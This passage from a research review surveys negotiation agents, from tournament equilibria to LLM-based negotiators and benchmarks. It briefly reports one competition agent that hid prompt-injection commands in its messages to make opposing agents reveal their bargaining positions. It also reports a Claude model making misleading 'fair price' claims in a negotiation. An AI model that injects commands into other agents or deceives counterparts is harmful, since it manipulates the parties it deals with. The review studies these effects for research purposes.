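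If everybody in the 2018 table starts with Meng Wan, designers switch to Beta One, which scores highest against it, at 0.69. Once everybody uses Beta One, they stay, because no agent scores higher against it than the 0.708 it gets against itself. If everybody starts with AgreeableAgent2018 instead, they switch to MiCRO and stay there, each scoring 0.745. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the agent a population starts with determines which one it reaches.

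The tipping point between them follows from the same table. If q is the share of opponents that use MiCRO and the rest use Beta One, the two agents do equally well when

0.745q + 0.685(1 − q) = 0.686q + 0.708(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.28. A designer does better with Beta One when q is lower than this and with MiCRO when it is higher. De Jonge found a mixed equilibrium at the same point, where each side gets 0.702, which is less than each would get if everyone used Beta One or everyone used MiCRO.

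In the comparisons with the 2012, 2013 and 2019 agents, the only equilibrium in which neither side chose its strategy at random was the one where both used MiCRO. This is stronger evidence for MiCRO than its narrow lead in the averages, but it applies only to the agents in the tables. A designer could still write a new agent that exploits MiCRO, like the inconsistent opponent that got it to accept E.

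MiCRO's results in the annual competition show how much an agent's average score can differ from its performance in an equilibrium analysis. In 2022 its average score placed it ninth of 19, yet a later analysis found that it formed the best equilibrium among all the agents submitted that year. The two results can differ because the average includes negotiations against agents that nobody would keep using once they could switch. In 2023 MiCRO came second of 15.

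### Three agents at the table

Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa extended the strategy to three or more parties in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*. Their version makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. If it instead matched only the opponent that had made the most different offers, two MiCRO agents could keep answering each other's concessions while a third agent conceded nothing.

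They also had to count acceptances as concessions. With three parties, one agent can accept an offer that another refuses, and the negotiation continues. If the acceptance didn't count, the other two might wait indefinitely for a new offer from an agent that was already willing to agree.

In tests on ten domains from the 2015 competition, MiCRO negotiated against the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. The tests covered every possible group of three agents, including groups with several copies of the same agent.

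| Agent | Average utility | Average utility when there was a deal | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. PonPoko got slightly better deals than MiCRO but failed to reach a deal more often. Atlas3 almost always reached a deal and had the lowest average.

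The analysis of switching again gave two equilibria, one in which all three sides use MiCRO and one in which all three use PonPoko. The first is secure, because each MiCRO agent gets 0.837 and would get at most 0.759 by switching. The second is doubtful, because a PonPoko agent that switched to MiCRO would get 0.744 instead of 0.746, a difference too small to rely on.

A group of two MiCRO agents and one PonPoko produces the two lowest scores for any agent in any group, 0.631 for each MiCRO agent and 0.615 for PonPoko. Many of these negotiations probably fail, since PonPoko concedes reluctantly and MiCRO waits for the slowest opponent.

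This makes it difficult for a group using PonPoko to switch to MiCRO, even though each side would gain 0.09 if all three did. The first to switch loses almost nothing. The second drops from 0.693 to 0.631 and recovers the loss only if the third switches too.

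## Negotiators built on language models

The agents in those tournaments could only make, accept or refuse offers. An agent built on a language model can also ask questions, give reasons, bluff and read what its opponent writes. A supplier can state its priorities in one sentence, such as "we can't move on price, but delivery is flexible." But that statement may be false, and unlike an offer, it doesn't commit the supplier to anything.

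The earlier agents also stored their estimates of u2 or the opponent's limit as numbers. A language model can produce its next offer directly from the conversation, without writing out any estimate of the other side. Its opponent model is then implicit, as it was in the sequence models that learned to recognise their co-players in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Turning words into probabilities

In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi and colleagues keep the opponent model explicit and use a language model only to read. It reduces each message to a signal z, which consists of a target (an issue, an option, or a comparison between two of them) and a stance such as "prefer" or "oppose". Bayes' rule then gets one more factor:

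P(h | ω, z) ∝ P(h) · P(ω | h) · P(z | h)

If the opponent says that an issue matters to it, P(z | h) is that issue's weight under hypothesis h. For the supplier that gives either price or delivery a weight of 0.8, the statement that price matters has probability 0.8 under "price first" and 0.2 under "delivery first", so that one statement favours "price first" by 4 to 1.

The method assumes that the opponent is sincere. A supplier that cares most about delivery can wrongly shift the odds to 64 to 1 in favour of "price first" by making three statements that price matters. Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability parameter. For example, if agent 1 assumed that half of such statements carried no information, each one would favour "price first" by only about 1.9 to 1.

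The method was tested on a six-party negotiation over a sports facility, with five issues and 24 rounds. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six parties. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, and each method was used in 500 negotiations.

| How agents estimate preferences | All six agree, only the leader estimates | All six agree, everyone estimates | Mean squared error of the leader's estimates |
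|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, from offers and words | 0.46 | 0.62 | 159 |
| Bayesian, from offers only | 0.45 | 0.56 | 189 |
| Language model guesses the scores | 0.40 | 0.32 | 163 |

Agents that negotiated without any explicit estimate reached full agreement in 37% of their negotiations. The older, offers-only model raised this to 56%, and adding words raised it to 62%, so most of the improvement came from the older model. Words didn't help agents reach the easier goal of a deal between at least five parties, including the two with a veto. They reached it 89% of the time with words and 92% without.

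The language model's direct guesses were almost as accurate on average as the full method's estimates, but they led to far fewer agreements than the less accurate offers-only model. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain these results.

The method also estimates only preferences, and Konishi and colleagues leave the inference of reservation values to future work.

### Testing beliefs against a known opponent

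When two language models negotiate, nobody knows the correct estimate of either side, so it is unclear whether a bad deal came from a bad estimate or from bad use of a good one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, separated these causes with a test called TERMS-Bench. The tested model haggles over a price with a simulated counterpart whose reservation price r, urgency (between 0 and 1) and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden.

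The counterpart moves a fraction f of the way from its last price p to its reservation price, with some random noise:

next price = p − f · (p − r) + noise

The fraction is larger for an urgent or conciliatory counterpart and smaller for an aggressive one. It also shrinks if the tested model has just made a large concession, so the counterpart then concedes less. Suppose a seller with a reservation price of 60 asks for 100 and f is 0.25. Its next prices are 90 and 82.50. If f is constant and there is no noise, these three prices are enough to calculate the reservation price, because each drop is three-quarters of the one before.

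A second language model writes the counterpart's messages. Their tone reflects the hidden stance in some versions of the test and is neutral in others. The messages never affect the price.

After each round, the tested model reports its beliefs about all three hidden values. Its belief error is the average of its reservation price error, its urgency error and its Brier score for stance, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities it gave and the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Each played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price that suited both sides.

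| Model | Belief error | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.228 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 0.64 |

Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least accurate, but Gemini got better deals than Grok. Across all 13, the rank correlation between belief accuracy and deal quality is about 0.36, which could easily be chance with so few models. The leading models' beliefs also didn't become more accurate over ten rounds, even though every new price was further evidence.

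Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the missing information and compared each one with a near-optimal policy calculated from the rules of the simulation. Providing the correct probabilities for the hidden values closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, and 18% of it for Grok 4.20. Revealing the actual values closed the whole gap for both models.

These models could act on a known limit but not on a range of possible limits. The target rule handles such a range by turning an uncertain forecast into a demand. Revealing the values helped partly because it removed uncertainty, but the near-optimal policy did well while working from probabilities.

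All 13 models got between 0.009 and 0.063 less of the gain when the counterpart's tone revealed its stance than when the tone was neutral. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models conceding too much to friendly messages and reacting badly to pressure. The loss was smaller in a version of the test that used real product prices from Amazon, which gave the models a public reference price to rely on.

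### Knowing the other side's priorities without using them

The same weakness appears in negotiations over several issues. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. The written reasoning of the models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, showed that agents given the list identified those priorities correctly and early.

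When only the seller had the list, the buyer's utility rose and the seller's fell. The seller used the list to make offers that favored the buyer, but didn't reliably ask for anything in return. An agent following the standard rule for choosing offers would also propose what the buyer likes, but would choose only from deals that meet its own demand.

The final deals depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on what the two sides wanted. Cosentino and colleagues had the agents name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

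*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found a similar problem in price negotiations. Agents that knew more about the other side made softer opening offers and conceded more, so the information didn't get them a better price. The agents also made misleading statements. In one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller with a reservation price of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a "fair price".

Language models can still be good negotiators by human standards. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students with a semester of negotiation training. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models realised more of the possible gain in supply-chain bargaining and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Later models may therefore use their beliefs better than the models tested in TERMS-Bench did.

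Training on negotiation helps too. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to sell to several buyers. The model's share of the available gain rose from 0.19 to 0.77, and it never sold below cost in 256 test negotiations. Larger models without this training sold below cost in up to 38% of cases.

### Leaving the price to a formula

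A designer can also use a language model to handle the conversation but not to set the price. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes such a system for freight brokers, who negotiate with carriers over thousands of loads a day. A time-based formula sets every offer, and a language model only translates between the formula and ordinary sentences.

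The formula has no model of the carrier. Its concession shape depends on the spread, which is the percentage gap between the broker's lowest rate and its target rate:

γ = 3 / spread

With a 1% spread, γ is 3 and the broker concedes early, because it has little to gain by holding out. With a 7.5% spread, γ is 0.4 and it concedes late.

The broker's target can change during a negotiation, for instance when fuel prices jump, and a plain formula might then produce an offer lower than the previous one. Suppose the lowest rate is $2,000, the target is $2,200 and there are ten rounds. In round 8 the broker offers $2,095. If the target then drops to $2,100, the formula's new curve of offers gives only $2,084 for round 9. The system instead finds the first step on the new curve that is no lower than its last offer, here $2,100, and continues from there. If the new target is below the last offer,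 the system repeats that offer. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the broker's offers never go down.

They ran 115,125 simulated negotiations, including 105,000 between rule-based brokers and five types of rule-based carrier. "Savings" is the share of its price range that the broker kept. In the fourth column, a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Broker | Deals | Savings per deal | Savings per negotiation | Offers withdrawn per negotiation |
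|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, late concessions (γ = 0.6) | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Fixed, linear | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Fixed, early concessions (γ = 2) | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Spread-based formula | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.45 | 0 |

The spread-based formula did slightly worse overall than every alternative, but it guarantees that no offer is ever withdrawn. A real carrier might take a withdrawn offer as bad faith. Tit-for-tat also led to no withdrawals, though it sometimes came within a few cents of one.

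Nguyen and colleagues also compared the formula with a 20-billion-parameter language model that set its own prices. The language model made deals in 69.6% of negotiations, compared with 64.4% for the formula, a difference that could be chance. It saved less per deal (0.642 compared with 0.690). Multiplying the two figures gives the average saving per negotiation, counting failed negotiations as zero, which is about 0.45 for the language model and 0.44 for the formula. The language model withdrew 2.6 offers per negotiation, which its instructions didn't forbid. It did much better against stubborn carriers, making deals in 33% of negotiations with the toughest type, compared with 4% for the formula.

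*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a freight tournament in which nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest conventional agents and won none. One of those agents calculated expected utilities, and the other had learned to imitate a stronger agent's offers. The language models were older open-weight ones with at most 72 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Llama 3.3 70B did earn the highest average profit of any agent when it played the shipper, but its lead wasn't statistically significant.

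### Which styles win competitions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, so only the instructions differed. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job.

Another language model rated how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents made more deals but earned less per deal than colder agents did. In the lease and job negotiations, they still earned more points overall. Dominant agents earned more per deal but reduced the total gain for the two sides. This is the trade-off between a low and a high target value, although the ratings are only correlated with these outcomes.

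The agent that claimed the most value got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, rather than inferring their limits, by hiding commands in its messages (prompt injection). It then answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents rated it in the bottom 4% for how the negotiation felt, so it didn't win the overall prize. The overall winner wrote out a plan before negotiating, covering its own goals and limits and the other side's likely priorities, and protected the plan from prompt injection. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations.

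A newer contest, the GLEE Competition, ran from 1 to 29 August 2026 and mixed people, language models and rule-based programs. They played three games, which the organisers call bargaining (splitting a sum that shrinks with delay), negotiation (haggling over a price) and persuasion (recommending products to a buyer). A player's score depended on how its payoff ranked among those of others in the same role under the same conditions.

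In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) describe their competition entry, a program that used message templates and never called a language model. Their account came 26th of 71. In bargaining, the program first asked for about what the top tenth of players earned in that position, then lowered its demand over the rounds. This approach models opponents in general and includes little about the current one. Removing it from the program lowered performance by about 3 to 4 percentile points in replays of recorded games.

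Its last-minute ultimatums in the price game were also effective. It offered opponents roughly their reservation values at the last opportunity, and 670 of 738 accepted. This is some evidence that opponents won't refuse such offers on principle, at least when many of them are programs.

Srivastava and Aqlan found that 93% of bargaining opponents who both refused and accepted offers behaved as if they had a fixed limit throughout the game. This is weaker evidence of a fixed limit than it seems, because the program generally raised its offer after a refusal, and an opponent whose limit was falling would then usually have looked the same.

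Models of the individual opponent did less well. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, combined explicit Bayesian estimates with messages from a language model and came 55th of 198 teams. In simulated games, replacing the estimates with fixed guesses changed the bargaining score from 0.238 to 0.234 and the negotiation score from −0.251 to −0.262, both within the noise. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) found in randomised tests that prices learned from live play helped in negotiation, but a better-fitted model of bargaining opponents didn't help. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) found no clear difference in live games between agents that used information about their opponents and agents that didn't, although its samples were small.

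The wording of messages mattered mainly in persuasion. Buyers bought the product after 31% to 66% of Arnold's messages, depending on the moral appeal. The rates differed partly because some messages honestly advised against buying, including half of those with the least successful appeal. In the price game, opponents accepted 3% to 5% of offers whatever the appeal.

### What a designer can check

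An explicit opponent model lets a designer find which step failed. In Arnold's program, one odd offer raised the estimate of an opponent's discount factor from 0.82 to 0.92, and the program responded with a large concession. Arnold traced the mistake to the update, reduced the effect of any single offer, and kept the incident as an automatic test. For price negotiation, the program more cautiously treated only refused prices as evidence of the opponent's limit, because a counter-offer may be a bluff.

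A designer can also check that a program with explicit rules followed them. Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 139,072 of their program's decisions and reproduced all but one. Such checks don't show that the rules were right. A program that assumes the wrong concession line or believes every statement will make the same mistake each time, and an opponent that discovers this can exploit it.

When the opponent model is implicit, a designer can prompt the language model for its estimate of the opponent, as TERMS-Bench does, or read its reasoning, as Cosentino and colleagues did. Neither method shows that the stated estimate determines the next offer. A more direct test is to change one input and see whether the offer changes. If revealing the opponent's limit doesn't change the offer, the agent isn't using that limit. If the agent concedes more when the same price comes with a friendlier message,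 the tone is affecting its demand, whether or not the tone is informative about the opponent.

An implicit model can use evidence that nobody thought to include in a list of hypotheses, such as a supplier's remark that its warehouse is full. But anything else the opponent writes, including hidden commands, can also affect the price. A designer can limit the damage with ordinary code that blocks any deal below the agent's reservation value. This would have stopped the sales below cost, but an opponent can still talk the agent down to that value.

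The freight formula avoids this risk because it doesn't use the carrier's messages, but it also can't take the full warehouse into account. If a designer added estimates drawn from those messages, as in Konishi and colleagues' method, a carrier could influence the price by lying.
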